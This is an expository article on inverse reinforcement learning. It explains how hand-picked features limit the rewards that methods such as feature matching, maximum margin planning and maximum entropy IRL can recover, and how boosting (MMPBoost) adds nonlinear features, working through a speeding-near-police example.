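# Feature choice in inverse reinforcement learning: why hand-picked features limit the learned reward, and how boosting and kernels address it

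## Inverse reinforcement learning and the linear reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function, a numerical measure of what an agent is trying to achieve, from examples of the agent's behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward and an algorithm finds behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Researchers took up IRL because rewards are hard to write by hand. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) use the example of highway driving, where a driver balances following distance, speed, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. They wrote that they could both drive competently, but neither was confident he could assign numbers to these trade-offs.

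Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell recount in *Learning to Search* that Kalman posed a version of inverse reinforcement learning for linear control systems in 1964, before it had that name. Methods for general decision problems followed from 2000 onwards. Except on small problems, where one can list a reward for each state, the classical methods return a reward that is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a situation that a person selects in advance. Later methods loosen this restriction, either by adding features during learning or by using kernels, which are similarity functions that stand in for an unlimited number of features.

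One could also copy the expert's actions directly, without learning a reward. For example, ALVINN, an early self-steering vehicle, used a neural network to predict the steering angle from an image of the road. Ratliff and his co-authors call such systems myopic, because the features of the present moment have to capture everything about an action's distant consequences. With a learned reward, a planner works out those consequences instead.

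### Decision processes and visitation counts

The usual setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over starting states, transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s,a)$ that depend only on the current state $s$ and action $a$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward $t$ steps ahead count $\gamma^t$ times as much as a reward now. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the discounted reward it collects on average:

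$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(S_t, A_t)\right]$$

It is often handier to count first and add up rewards afterwards. The visitation count of a state-action pair is the discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state,

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \sum_t \gamma^t P(S_t = s, A_t = a),$$

and the return is then $V(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$. A policy cannot have just any counts. What leaves a state has to equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted flow arriving from elsewhere. But once the counts are known, the return under any reward is a plain weighted sum.

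A small example makes this concrete. A driver likes speed, except near police, and is indifferent to driving slowly. Four situations can arise:

| Speed | Police | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Not near | 1 |
| Fast | Near | -1 |
| Slow | Not near | 0 |
| Slow | Near | 0 |

Here the state is whether police are near, and the action is the driver's choice of speed. Suppose police are near a quarter of the time, whatever the driver does, and $\gamma = 0.9$, so the counts add up to 10. A driver who speeds only on a clear road has a count of 7.5 in the first row and 2.5 in the last, and earns 7.5. A driver who always speeds has 7.5 in the first row and 2.5 in the second, and earns 5.

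### The inverse problem and the zero reward

Ng and Russell (2000) stated the problem for MDPs in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Given an MDP without its reward and either an optimal policy or a finite set of trajectories from one, the task is to find a reward under which that policy is optimal. They characterised the full set of such rewards, which is inconveniently large.

The least useful reward that fits the expert's behaviour is the one that is zero everywhere. Under it, every policy has a return of zero, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. Zeros in the last column of the table would explain the cautious driver, but they would explain a driver who speeds only past police cars equally well. More demonstrations do not help, since the zero reward fits those too. Many nonzero rewards also fit the same behaviour. Ng and Russell's heuristic is to prefer, among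 the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from the alternatives, which a linear program can find efficiently. This is a reasonable way to break ties, but the preference comes from the researcher, not the data.

### Linear rewards and the feature-matching argument

Abbeel and Ng got around the problem by changing the goal. They assumed that the true reward is linear,

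$$R(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,\phi_j(s,a),$$

where the feature map $\phi$ assigns each state-action pair a list of $k$ numbers and the weights $w$ are unknown. (They wrote the features as functions of the state alone, and noted that actions make no difference to the method.) Substituting this into the return and moving the constant weights outside the expectation gives

$$V(\pi) = w \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(S_t,A_t)\right] = w \cdot \mu(\pi).$$

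The vector $\mu(\pi)$ holds the policy's feature expectations, the expected discounted total of each feature under $\pi$. In terms of visitation counts, $\mu(\pi) = \sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)$.

Now take the expert's policy $\pi_E$ and some other policy $\pi$ with the same feature expectations. Their returns are $w\cdot\mu(\pi_E)$ and $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$, and these are equal whatever $w$ is. So a learner that reproduces the expert's feature totals does exactly as well as the expert by the expert's own standard, without ever finding out what that standard was. Approximate matching is enough for approximate success. If the two vectors lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of each other and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, then

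$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi) - w\cdot\mu(\pi_E)| \le \|w\|_2\,\|\mu(\pi)-\mu(\pi_E)\|_2 \le \epsilon.$$

The guarantee covers only performance, and it holds for any reward that is linear in those particular features. Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm may not recover the true reward.

It is easy to see why the linear form caught on. It shrinks the unknown: in one of Abbeel and Ng's experiments a grid of 16,384 cells needed only 64 weights, one for each block of cells. It also makes the expert's side of the comparison something one can measure, by averaging feature totals over recorded trajectories. The number of trajectories that suffices for a return within $\epsilon$ of the expert's, with probability at least $1-\delta$, is

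$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta},$$

in which the number of states does not appear. This is a worst-case figure and not a small one. With 64 features, $\gamma = 0.99$, a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible return and a 5% chance of failure, it comes to about 100,000 trajectories. Still, it grows only slightly faster than the number of features, however large the world is. And weights travel: once learned on one map, they assign a reward to every location on another map that has the same features.

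### Three ways to fit the weights

Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm tries to satisfy the matching condition directly. It sets a point $\bar\mu$ to the feature expectations of an arbitrary policy, then updates it by repeating the following steps.

1. Set the weights to the remaining gap, $w = \mu_E - \bar\mu$, where $\mu_E$ is the expert's estimated feature expectations.
2. Find the optimal policy for the reward $w\cdot\phi$ and compute its feature expectations $\mu$.
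3. Move $\bar\mu$ to the point nearest $\mu_E$ on the line through $\bar\mu$ and $\mu$:

$$\bar\mu \leftarrow \bar\mu + \frac{(\mu-\bar\mu)\cdot(\mu_E-\bar\mu)}{(\mu-\bar\mu)\cdot(\mu-\bar\mu)}\,(\mu-\bar\mu)$$

The loop stops when the gap is smaller than $\epsilon$. Abbeel and Ng prove that this happens after a number of rounds that again depends on $k$, $\gamma$ and $\epsilon$ but not on the number of states. The loop produces a collection of policies, which the learner mixes to match the expert, drawing one at random at the start of each run and following it until the run ends.

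That mixture is the method's weakness. In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff and colleagues argue that on real problems there is almost never an optimal policy with the demonstrated feature totals, because experts are rarely optimal and do not act inside the simplified model that the robot plans with. Infinitely many mixtures then satisfy the matching condition, and they can behave very differently.

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, dropped matching as the goal and looked for a reward under which a planner reproduces the demonstration itself. Each training example $i$ supplies an MDP, a matrix $F_i$ with the features of every state-action pair, the visitation counts $\rho_i$ of the demonstration, and a loss vector $l_i$ that says how bad each state-action pair would be as a departure from it. A simple choice of loss is 0 along the demonstrated path and 1 everywhere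 else. In its plainest form the objective, a regularised risk, is

$$c(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\max_{\rho}\,(w^\top F_i + l_i^\top)\rho - w^\top F_i\rho_i\right] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2.$$

The maximum inside the bracket is computed by loss-augmented planning, which searches for the best policy while adding a bonus for every departure from the demonstration. (Much of the planning literature uses cost, or negative reward, so there the same method lowers the cost of departures.) The bracket reaches zero only if the demonstration's reward exceeds every other policy's by at least that policy's loss. The zero reward doesn't meet this condition, because with $w=0$ the bracket equals the largest loss of any available policy. The last term keeps the weights small. Without it, the learner could increase any lead in reward by scaling up all the weights.

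The objective is convex but has kinks, so Ratliff and his co-authors descend along a subgradient, which plays the part of the gradient where no unique slope exists:

$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,(\rho_i^* - \rho_i) + \lambda w$$

Here $\rho_i^*$ contains the visitation counts of the loss-augmented plan. The update subtracts a multiple of $g$, which lowers the weight of features the plan accumulates more of than the expert did and raises the weight of features it accumulates less of. Each step runs a planner once per example, and any fast planner will do. The experiments used A*, a standard shortest-path search. Training on the same map taught it to follow roads or to keep out of sight, depending on which path was drawn as the example.

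A margin is a lot to require of imperfect data. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the method suffers when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than everything else. They went back to feature matching and repaired its ambiguity with a probability model. Of all the distributions over paths that match the expert's feature totals, they take the one with the highest entropy, that is, the one that expresses no preference beyond what matching requires. When actions have certain outcomes, that distribution is

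$$P(\zeta \mid w) = \frac{e^{\,w\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(w)},$$

where $f_\zeta$ is the sum of the features along the path $\zeta$ and $Z(w)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. A mistake by the expert is now merely improbable, where a margin method would have to treat it as a violation. The zero reward also loses its power to explain everything, because it predicts that all paths are equally likely. *Reward identification in inverse reinforcement learning* makes the general point that, in the maximum entropy setting, constant rewards cannot rationalise all behaviour.

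Fitting means raising the likelihood of the demonstrations, whose logarithm (averaged over the demonstrations) has the gradient

$$\nabla L(w) = \tilde f - \sum_s D_s\,\phi(s),$$

with $\tilde f$ the expert's average feature totals and $D_s$ the model's expected number of visits to state $s$. This is nearly the update of maximum margin planning. The difference lies in what the learner holds up against the expert: there it was the single best loss-augmented plan, here it is an average over all paths. At the optimum the gradient vanishes, the feature expectations match, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies.

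Ziebart and colleagues tested the model on more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On withheld trips, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 75.3% for maximum margin planning and 72.4% for a baseline that predicts the fastest route. The gain is statistically significant, but the fastest-route baseline, which learns no preferences, came within 6.4 percentage points of the model.

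When actions have uncertain outcomes, the 2008 model relies on an approximation, and the principle of maximising trajectory entropy is itself a problem. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the entropy of a whole trajectory includes the randomness of the environment, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky results. Maximum causal entropy, a later formulation by Ziebart, counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices, $\mathbb{E}[-\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(A_t \mid S_t)]$. It keeps the same matching constraint and linear reward.

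### What the designer supplies

All three methods learn $w$ from data but rely on a person to choose $\phi$. Abbeel and Ng suggest features for driving such as whether the car has just collided with another and whether it is in the middle lane. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich describe maps of elevation, slope and vegetation for outdoor robots. The taxi study used 22 features, which recorded the miles driven on each category of road (by type, speed and number of lanes) and the number of turns of each kind. Before training the model on any traces, someone had to decide which properties a driver might care about and how to record them.

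In *Maximum Margin Planning (MMP)*, an online overview of their research, Ratliff, Bagnell and colleagues list feature selection among roboticists' most common complaints about machine learning. They add that finding a rich enough set of features is often tricky. For the driver in the table, the obvious features are two numbers, one for speed and one for the presence of police.

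## How the choice of features limits the rewards that can be recovered

A method's reward class is the set of all rewards it can return. For the methods above, the feature map determines this class. If the expert's reward lies outside the class, no choice of weights can represent it, and extra data only makes the estimate of the wrong weights more stable.

A reward can fall outside the class because of a missing combination or a missing measurement. The base features are the raw quantities measured in each state, such as the car's speed or the presence of police. A combination is missing when the base features contain everything the reward depends on, but no weighted sum of the chosen features expresses the reward. A measurement is missing when the reward depends on something that nobody recorded, so the learner cannot distinguish two situations that the expert values differently.

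Let $b(s,a)$ be the base features of a state-action pair. When a combination is missing, $R = f(b)$ for some function $f$, but $f$ is not a weighted sum of the entries of $\phi$. A more flexible function of the same measurements can fix this. When a measurement is missing, there are two pairs with the same $b$ but different rewards, so no function of $b$ can represent the reward, however flexible it is.

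### The driver's reward is not a weighted sum

Give the learner three features for the driver who likes speed except near police: *fast* (1 at high speed, otherwise 0), *police* (1 when police are near, otherwise 0) and a constant 1. A linear reward is then

$$R = w_0 + w_f\,\text{fast} + w_p\,\text{police}.$$

The reward for driving slowly is 0 with or without police, so $w_0 = 0$ and $w_p = 0$. The reward for driving fast with no police nearby is 1, so $w_f = 1$. The formula then gives a reward of 1 for driving fast near police, but the true reward is -1.

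A linear reward with these features cannot match even the driver's preferences, let alone the exact reward values. Switching from slow to fast changes the reward by $w_f$, whether the road is clear or police are nearby. To match the driver's preferences, this change would have to be positive on a clear road and negative near police.

If the four situations count equally, the best least-squares fit has a constant of 0.5, a weight of -1 on police and a weight of 0 on speed. It predicts 0.5 without police and -0.5 with police, so it is wrong by 0.5 in every situation. No other weights have a smaller worst error. The true gain from speeding is 2 higher on a clear road than near police, but a linear reward gives the same gain in both cases. The sizes of the four errors must therefore add up to at least 2, so at least one error is 0.5 or more.

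The fit therefore gives no weight to speed, the only thing the driver controls. A planner using this fit would score all speeds equally. If it could also choose a route, it would detour around police cars even when driving slowly, which this driver has no reason to do.

One more feature, the product of *fast* and *police*, repairs everything:

$$R = \text{fast} - 2\,(\text{fast}\times\text{police})$$

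The car needs no new sensor for this, only a different formula.

The same thing happens in standard control problems. Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024), in *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used three simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and swinging a two-link arm above a set height (Acrobot). They trained an expert on each task's true reward, recorded 100 or 200 trajectories, and ran maximum entropy IRL with several feature lists. They then scored the learned policies by the true reward, averaging over ten test runs (higher is better):

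| Features | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | -467.78 | 8.4 | -500 |
| State variables, their squares and products | -220.81 | 114.71 | -132.32 |
| Subset of these, chosen automatically | -216.84 | 454.9 | -134.64 |
| Hand-picked | -214.13 | 92.86 | -500 |
| Benchmark policy trained on the true reward | -156.99 | 500 | -73.50 |

The state variables in Pendulum, Acrobot and CartPole describe each system completely, but a weighted sum of them still fails on all three tasks. Squares and products of these variables close most of the gap on Pendulum and Acrobot, but much less of it on CartPole. The hand-picked features, which came from domain expertise and repeated trial and error, failed on two of the three tasks. That result deserves some caution because the people who picked the features were also proposing an automatic alternative.

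### What feature matching leaves open

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee for feature matching needs a true reward that is linear in the features. Without that it can fail completely.

Let police be near half the time, whatever the driver does, and let $\gamma = 0.9$, so that the visitation counts again add up to 10. Three drivers then have identical feature expectations:

| Driver | Fast | Police | Constant | True return |
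|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast only on a clear road | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Tosses a coin for speed | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Fast only near police | 5 | 5 | 10 | -5 |

The expert, in the first row, earns a reward of 0.5 per step. The driver in the last row matches all of the expert's feature totals but earns -0.5 per step, so its return is 10 lower. Returns in this problem range from -5 to 5, so a learner that matches the expert's features perfectly may produce either the best or the worst possible driver.

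Refinements of feature matching do not solve this problem. Maximum causal entropy selects the most random of the matching policies, which is the coin toss. Maximum margin planning, with a loss of 1 for each departure from the demonstration, also fails. Every speed weight between -1 and 1 gives the same margin violation, and the police and constant terms cancel because no policy can change them. The penalty on large weights then sets all the weights to zero, so the method returns the zero reward, which the margin was meant to exclude.

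How bad can this get in general? Split the true reward into a linear part and a remainder $g$:

$$R(s,a) = w\cdot\phi(s,a) + g(s,a)$$

Suppose a policy $\pi$ matches the expert's feature expectations exactly. The linear parts of the two returns cancel, which leaves

$$V(\pi_E) - V(\pi) = \sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a) - \rho_\pi(s,a)\big)\,g(s,a).$$

Each set of visitation counts is non-negative and adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. The absolute differences between two such sets therefore add up to at most twice that, and so

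$$|V(\pi_E) - V(\pi)| \le \frac{2\max|g|}{1-\gamma}.$$

Many splits are possible, and the one with the smallest $\max|g|$ gives the tightest bound. For the driver, that smallest value is 0.5, so the bound is $2 \times 0.5 / 0.1 = 10$. The example attains this bound, so nobody can improve the general bound without further assumptions about the problem.

The number of demonstrations does not appear in this formula. A learner with unlimited data and perfect matching faces the same possible gap.

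The bound is still a worst case, because the remainder adds to the gap only where the two policies spend their time differently. In the earlier version of the example, where police are nearby a quarter of the time, the worst policy that matches the expert earns 2.5 and the expert earns 7.5. That gap of 5 is half of the 10 that the bound allows.

### When nobody measured the relevant quantity

Now suppose the car cannot detect police, and speed is the only base feature. Driving fast on a clear road and driving fast near police have the same description, so any function of it assigns them the same value. The true values are 1 and -1, and the best compromise is 0, which is wrong by 1 in both cases. A decision tree or neural network in place of the weighted sum would not help, because it would receive the same single number. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu,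 Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about reward learning in general: the chosen features restrict the rewards a robot can learn, however expressive the function on top of them is.

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, worked out how much a learner can lose when it sees only some of the features. In their setting, the true reward is linear in a full list of features $\phi$, with a weight vector $w$ of length 1. The learner receives only $A\phi$, where the matrix $A$ may delete features or blend several into one. Some directions in feature space disappear in the process: if $Av = 0$, two policies whose feature expectations differ by $v$ look the same to the learner. The teaching risk measures how much reward can hide in those directions:

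$$\text{risk}(A) = \max_{Av=0,\ \|v\|\le 1} w\cdot v$$

If $A$ only deletes features, this is the square root of the sum of the squared weights on the deleted features. It is 0 if $A$ deletes only irrelevant features and 1 if it deletes all the relevant ones.

Suppose the learner's policy matches the expert's features, as the learner sees them, to within $\epsilon$. Haug and colleagues prove that

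$$|V(\pi_E) - V(\pi)| < \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma(A)} + \text{risk}(A)\cdot \text{diam},$$

where diam is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies. The number $\sigma(A)$ is the smallest factor by which $A$ scales a vector perpendicular to the invisible directions (if $A$ only deletes features, $\sigma(A)=1$). The proof splits the difference between the two policies' feature expectations into a visible and an invisible part. The visible part has length less than $\epsilon/\sigma(A)$, because the learner matched it. The invisible part can be as long as diam, and each unit of its length changes the return by at most the teaching risk. Better matching shrinks the first term of the bound and leaves the second alone.

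Suppose the full list of features for the driver is *fast* and *fast × police*. After scaling to length 1, their weights are $1/\sqrt5$ and $-2/\sqrt5$. A learner that has only *fast* has a teaching risk of about 0.89. If police are nearby half the time, the diameter is about 11.2, and the bound allows a gap of 22.4 in the original reward units. The remainder bound gives 20, and the actual worst gap is 10. The teaching risk would be the same if the learner also had a feature for the presence of police but still lacked the product feature, because the presence of police has no weight of its own in the driver's reward. Teaching risk therefore measures how much damage an incomplete list can do, but it does not distinguish a missing measurement from a missing combination.

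Better demonstrations do not make up for missing features, and an optimal demonstration is not always the safest one. In an artificial example from Haug and colleagues, an agent moves left or right along five cells whose rewards rise from negative on the left through zero in the middle to positive on the right. The learner can only tell whether it is in the middle cell. An optimal expert heads right and then alternates between the last two cells. A learner that heads left and alternates between the first two visits the middle cell just as often, so it matches the demonstration but performs terribly. The teacher can reduce this risk by demonstrating a worse policy, which goes to the middle and alternates between it and the cell to its right. The only other deterministic policy that matches this demonstration alternates between the middle cell and the cell to its left.

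The paper also shows that if the teaching risk is above zero, the expert's optimal policy is suboptimal under every nonzero reward the learner can express. The proof assumes that the set of achievable feature expectations has a smooth boundary. In a finite decision problem, that set has corners, where the claim can fail. For example, a driver who minds police only slightly, and values speeding near them at 0.9, speeds all the time, so a learner whose only feature is speed can explain the driver's behavior perfectly.

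The researchers gave learners random matrices $A$ on a 20-by-20 grid with 100 features and ran Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm. The learners' performance varied less when the teaching risk was lower. Many learners with a fairly high risk still did well, and the researchers call their bound overly conservative. High risk was also less harmful with less discounting, since an agent that gives more weight to future rewards needs to know about only one good place, even a distant one. However, computing the risk requires the true weights, so only a teacher who knows them can use it, and a learner cannot check itself this way.

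### Robots that lack the feature a person cares about

What a learner can check is whether the expert looks oddly inept. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, turned this into a method. Their robot models a person as someone who tends to choose low-cost trajectories:

$$P(x\mid\theta,\beta) \propto e^{-\beta\,\theta\cdot\Phi(x)}$$

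Here $\Phi(x)$ holds the feature totals of the trajectory $x$, $\theta$ is a weight vector of length 1, and $\beta$ measures how closely the person follows those weights. The person acts at random when $\beta = 0$ and almost perfectly when $\beta$ is large. Usually $\beta$ is fixed in advance, and the robot infers only which hypothesis $\theta$ is right. Bobu and colleagues infer both. If $\beta$ comes out low for every $\theta$, none of the robot's hypotheses explains the person's behaviour well.

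They tried this with 12 people who guided a robot arm holding a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had three features: efficiency of motion, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations produced high confidence in the correct weights. When they asked people to keep it away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, the inference spread its probability across all the weights at the lowest values of $\beta$, as one would hope when a feature is missing.

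That result did not hold from a different starting position, where some of the paths that avoided the person's body also stayed clear of the laptop. The robot inferred, with high confidence, that the person wanted to protect the laptop. This mistake is harmless while the laptop stays where it is, because the inferred reward favours much the same path. If somebody moves the laptop, the robot will avoid the laptop instead of the person. A recorded feature that happens to correlate with the missing one can hide the omission, and nothing in those demonstrations would reveal it.

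The robot's feature for another request, to keep the cup close to the table, was badly formed. It added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole path, so the ideal path under this formula drops to the table at once and stays there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, so the feature used a relevant quantity but did not match what they meant by staying close. A single demonstration left the weights ambiguous, and the robot needed all 12 demonstrations together to identify the table feature clearly.

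The same researchers also measured what a missing feature does to a robot that learns while it works. In this experiment people pushed the arm to correct it as it moved. The standard update changes the weights in proportion to the change in features that the push causes,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,(\Phi(x_D) - \Phi(x_R)),$$

where $x_R$ is the robot's planned path, $x_D$ is the path as deformed by the push, and $\alpha$ is a step size. Somebody who twists a tilted cup upright will usually also move the arm up or down a little. A robot with no feature for the cup's angle then treats the accidental change in height as a preference about height. The alternative version estimates $\beta$ from how efficiently the push achieves its effect on the known features, and learns less from pushes that look inefficient.

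Twelve participants used both versions on four tasks, without knowing how either worked. The robot had the feature that participants needed to correct in only two of the tasks. Bobu and colleagues measured regret as the distance between the feature totals of the desired path and those of the actual path. When the feature was missing, estimating $\beta$ reduced regret significantly (p = 0.001) and made the weights vary less during learning. When the robot had the feature, the two versions performed alike (p = 0.9991).

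The participants noticed less unintended learning with the new version (p = 0.0046), but their ratings of whether the robot did the task the way they wanted did not differ significantly between the versions (p = 0.348). This is unsurprising, because a robot that recognises an unexplained push can avoid learning the wrong thing but still has no feature for the right one. The study had only 12 participants, ten of whom had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told everyone which preference to teach.

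### Why a longer list is no simple cure

Giving the learner every feature anyone can think of doesn't fully solve the problem of missing measurements, because nobody can list everything a person might care about. In their 2022 article, Bobu and colleagues call an exhaustive list impossible for most real-world tasks.

Missing combinations can be generated mechanically, but their number grows exponentially with the number of base features. With $n$ yes/no base features, a linear reward can represent any function of them if it has one indicator for each of their $2^n$ joint settings. The driver needs only four indicators, but twenty base features need 1,048,576. Abbeel and Ng's sufficient number of demonstrations then rises from about 100,000, in the earlier calculation with 64 features, to about 3.7 billion. This is a worst-case figure, and fewer demonstrations are often enough in practice.

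Long lists also contain distractor features, which have no bearing on the expert's reward. Suppose a driver chooses between slow and fast ten times, and the list includes 1,000 irrelevant yes/no features that behave like coin tosses, such as whether the radio is on or whether the car ahead is red. On average, about one of them will match the driver's choice all ten times. With twenty choices, the expected number falls to about 0.001, so fairly few demonstrations are needed to rule out purely random distractors. Real distractors are harder to rule out because they can be correlated with the features that matter. If the driver slows down for police, who mostly patrol at night, then headlights, empty roads and late-night radio programmes also go along with slow driving, and more demonstrations from the same streets will not separate their effects from that of the police.

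Extra features can hurt performance even when the full list is short. On CartPole, the state variables, their squares and their products make only 14 candidate features, yet Baimukashev and colleagues scored 114.71 with all of them and 454.9 with a selected subset. They suggest noise or spurious correlations as the cause, though they did not isolate it. On the other two tasks, the full list did about as well as the subset.

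Designers who keep the list of features short still have to choose it well. Vasquez, Okal and Arras (2014), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning algorithms and features for robot navigation in crowds*, observe that researchers in their field typically pick features ad hoc, without systematically evaluating the alternatives. They built a software framework for studying the effects of features and learning algorithms, and compared two IRL approaches and several feature sets in large-scale simulations of a robot moving through crowds, using both objective and subjective measures. Such comparisons are useful because a new method often arrives together with new features, which makes it hard to know which of them produced the improvement.

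A neural network can also learn its own features from the raw state instead of using hand-picked ones. Its input must still contain the relevant quantity, and the problem of many rewards explaining the same demonstrations is especially severe. The 2022 article by Bobu and colleagues gives the example of a person who shows a robot how to carry a cup around a laptop. From one demonstration, the robot could equally conclude that the person wants the cup upright or likes curved paths. It needs a lot of varied data to tell these explanations apart.

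A larger class of rewards also makes a missing measurement harder to detect. In the 2020 study, Bobu and colleagues warn that a more expressive set of hypotheses is more likely to include a wrong one that explains the person's behaviour fairly well, so the robot treats the remaining misfit as noise. Each demonstration may also fit some hypothesis even though no single hypothesis fits them all, and the robot then needs much more input to detect the conflict.

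## Adding features by boosting

An algorithm can start with a short list of features and add new ones that correct the current reward's failures. This avoids the many unnecessary features that come from listing every combination in advance. Boosting, a machine-learning technique, works this way. It adds up many simple predictors, called weak learners, and trains each new one on the mistakes of the sum so far. A weak learner is often a small decision tree.

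Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues (2006), in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, applied boosting to maximum margin planning. They considered the original method's linear cost function arguably its most restrictive assumption. Their algorithm, MMPBoost, uses costs (negative rewards), so its planner looks for the path with the lowest total cost.

### Gradient descent over functions

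Linear maximum margin planning reduces its error by adjusting a list of weights. Boosting adjusts the cost function itself. In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff and colleagues write the margin objective for an arbitrary cost function $c$ of the base features $b$:

$$C[c] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_{s,a} c(b_i(s,a))\,\rho_i(s,a) - \min_{\rho}\sum_{s,a}\big(c(b_i(s,a)) - l_i(s,a)\big)\rho(s,a)\right]$$

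As before, $\rho_i$ contains the demonstration's visitation counts, and $l_i$ is the loss for departing from the demonstration. The bracket measures how much the demonstration's cost exceeds that of the lowest-cost loss-augmented plan, whose counts are $\rho_i^*$.

Now change the cost function slightly, from $c$ to $c + \epsilon h$, where $h$ is some other function of the base features. If the change is too small to alter the plan, the objective changes by

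$$\frac{\epsilon}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_i(s,a) - \rho_i^*(s,a)\big)\,h(b_i(s,a)).$$

To reduce the objective, $h$ should be positive where the planner goes and negative where the expert goes. The functional gradient collects this information for every point at once:

$$\nabla C[c] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_i(s,a) - \rho_i^*(s,a)\big)\,\delta_{b_i(s,a)}$$

Here $\delta_x$ is a spike at the point $x$ and zero everywhere else, so the gradient is a set of points labelled "raise the cost" along the planned path and "lower the cost" along the expert's path. It contains no information about any other point. A learner that applied it directly might change the cost of terrain with a brightness of 0.52 but not of terrain with a brightness of 0.53.

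The weak learner fills in the gaps. From a set $H$ of simple functions, it picks the one that agrees best with the labels,

$$h^* = \arg\max_{h\in H}\sum_j \alpha_j\,y_j\,h(x_j),$$

where $x_j$ is the vector of base features at a visited state-action pair, $y_j$ is 1 on the planned path and -1 on the expert's, and $\alpha_j$ is the number of visits. If $h$ can only take the values 1 and -1, this is ordinary classification with weighted examples. One can also minimise the squared error $\sum_j \alpha_j (y_j - h(x_j))^2$, which gives the same answer for such classifiers and keeps other functions from growing too large. The chosen function has a value for every possible input, so it changes the cost of places that neither path visited.

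If the expert's and planner's paths pass equally often through points with the same base features, their labels cancel. This is correct when the planner has learned to imitate the expert, but it also happens when the base features leave out a relevant measurement. If speed is the only base feature, for example, the labels for driving fast on a clear road cancel those for driving fast near police, and boosting can't learn a feature that distinguishes the two situations.

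### How MMPBoost builds a feature

MMPBoost repeats the following steps.

1. Fit the weights of the current features by maximum margin planning, and compute the loss-augmented cost of every state-action pair.
2. Run the planner on these costs.
3. Label the base features along the planned path 1 and those along the expert's path -1.
4. Train a classifier or regressor on the labelled points.
5. Apply it to every cell of every training map, and add its output to the feature list.

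The new feature then has the same standing as the old ones. In the next round, the fit can change its weight, reverse its sign or reduce the weight of a feature it has made redundant. Plain boosting would leave the earlier terms alone and only add to them. The cost is still a weighted sum of features, but the features are now nonlinear functions of the raw measurements. (Ratliff and colleagues mention kernels as another way to get a nonlinear cost, but warn that they can need extreme amounts of memory and computation.)

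One round of boosting is enough for the driver who likes speed except near police. Suppose police are near half the time. The best linear fit gave a reward of 0.5 on a clear road and -0.5 near police, regardless of speed, so the planner's speed depends only on the bonus for departing from the demonstration. The planner therefore drives slowly on a clear road and fast near police, the opposite of what the expert does.

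| Situation | Linear reward | Loss bonus | Who chooses it | Label | Linear reward minus 0.5 × label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, police not near | 0.5 | 0 | Expert | -1 | 1 |
| Slow, police not near | 0.5 | 1 | Planner | 1 | 0 |
| Fast, police near | -0.5 | 1 | Planner | 1 | -1 |
| Slow, police near | -0.5 | 0 | Expert | -1 | 0 |

A decision tree with two levels, which asks about speed and then about police, reproduces the labels perfectly. If the tree's output becomes a feature and receives a weight of -0.5, the last column is the driver's true reward. Written as a formula, the new feature is

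$$h = 1 - 2\,\text{fast} - 2\,\text{police} + 4\,(\text{fast}\times\text{police}),$$

so it contains the product that was missing from the original list.

A real learner would not arrive at exactly these numbers, because the linear fit in the table used the true rewards, which the learner doesn't have. Maximum margin planning would start from the zero reward, which leads to the same plan and the same tree. If the penalty on large weights is mild, the refit then gives the new feature a weight of -0.5 and everything else a weight of 0, so the expert's choices get a reward of 0.5 and the alternatives get -0.5. This reward captures the effect of speeding exactly, with a gain of 1 on a clear road and a loss of 1 near police. But it is the same for driving slowly past police as for driving fast on a clear road, an error that matters only if the driver can also choose a route.

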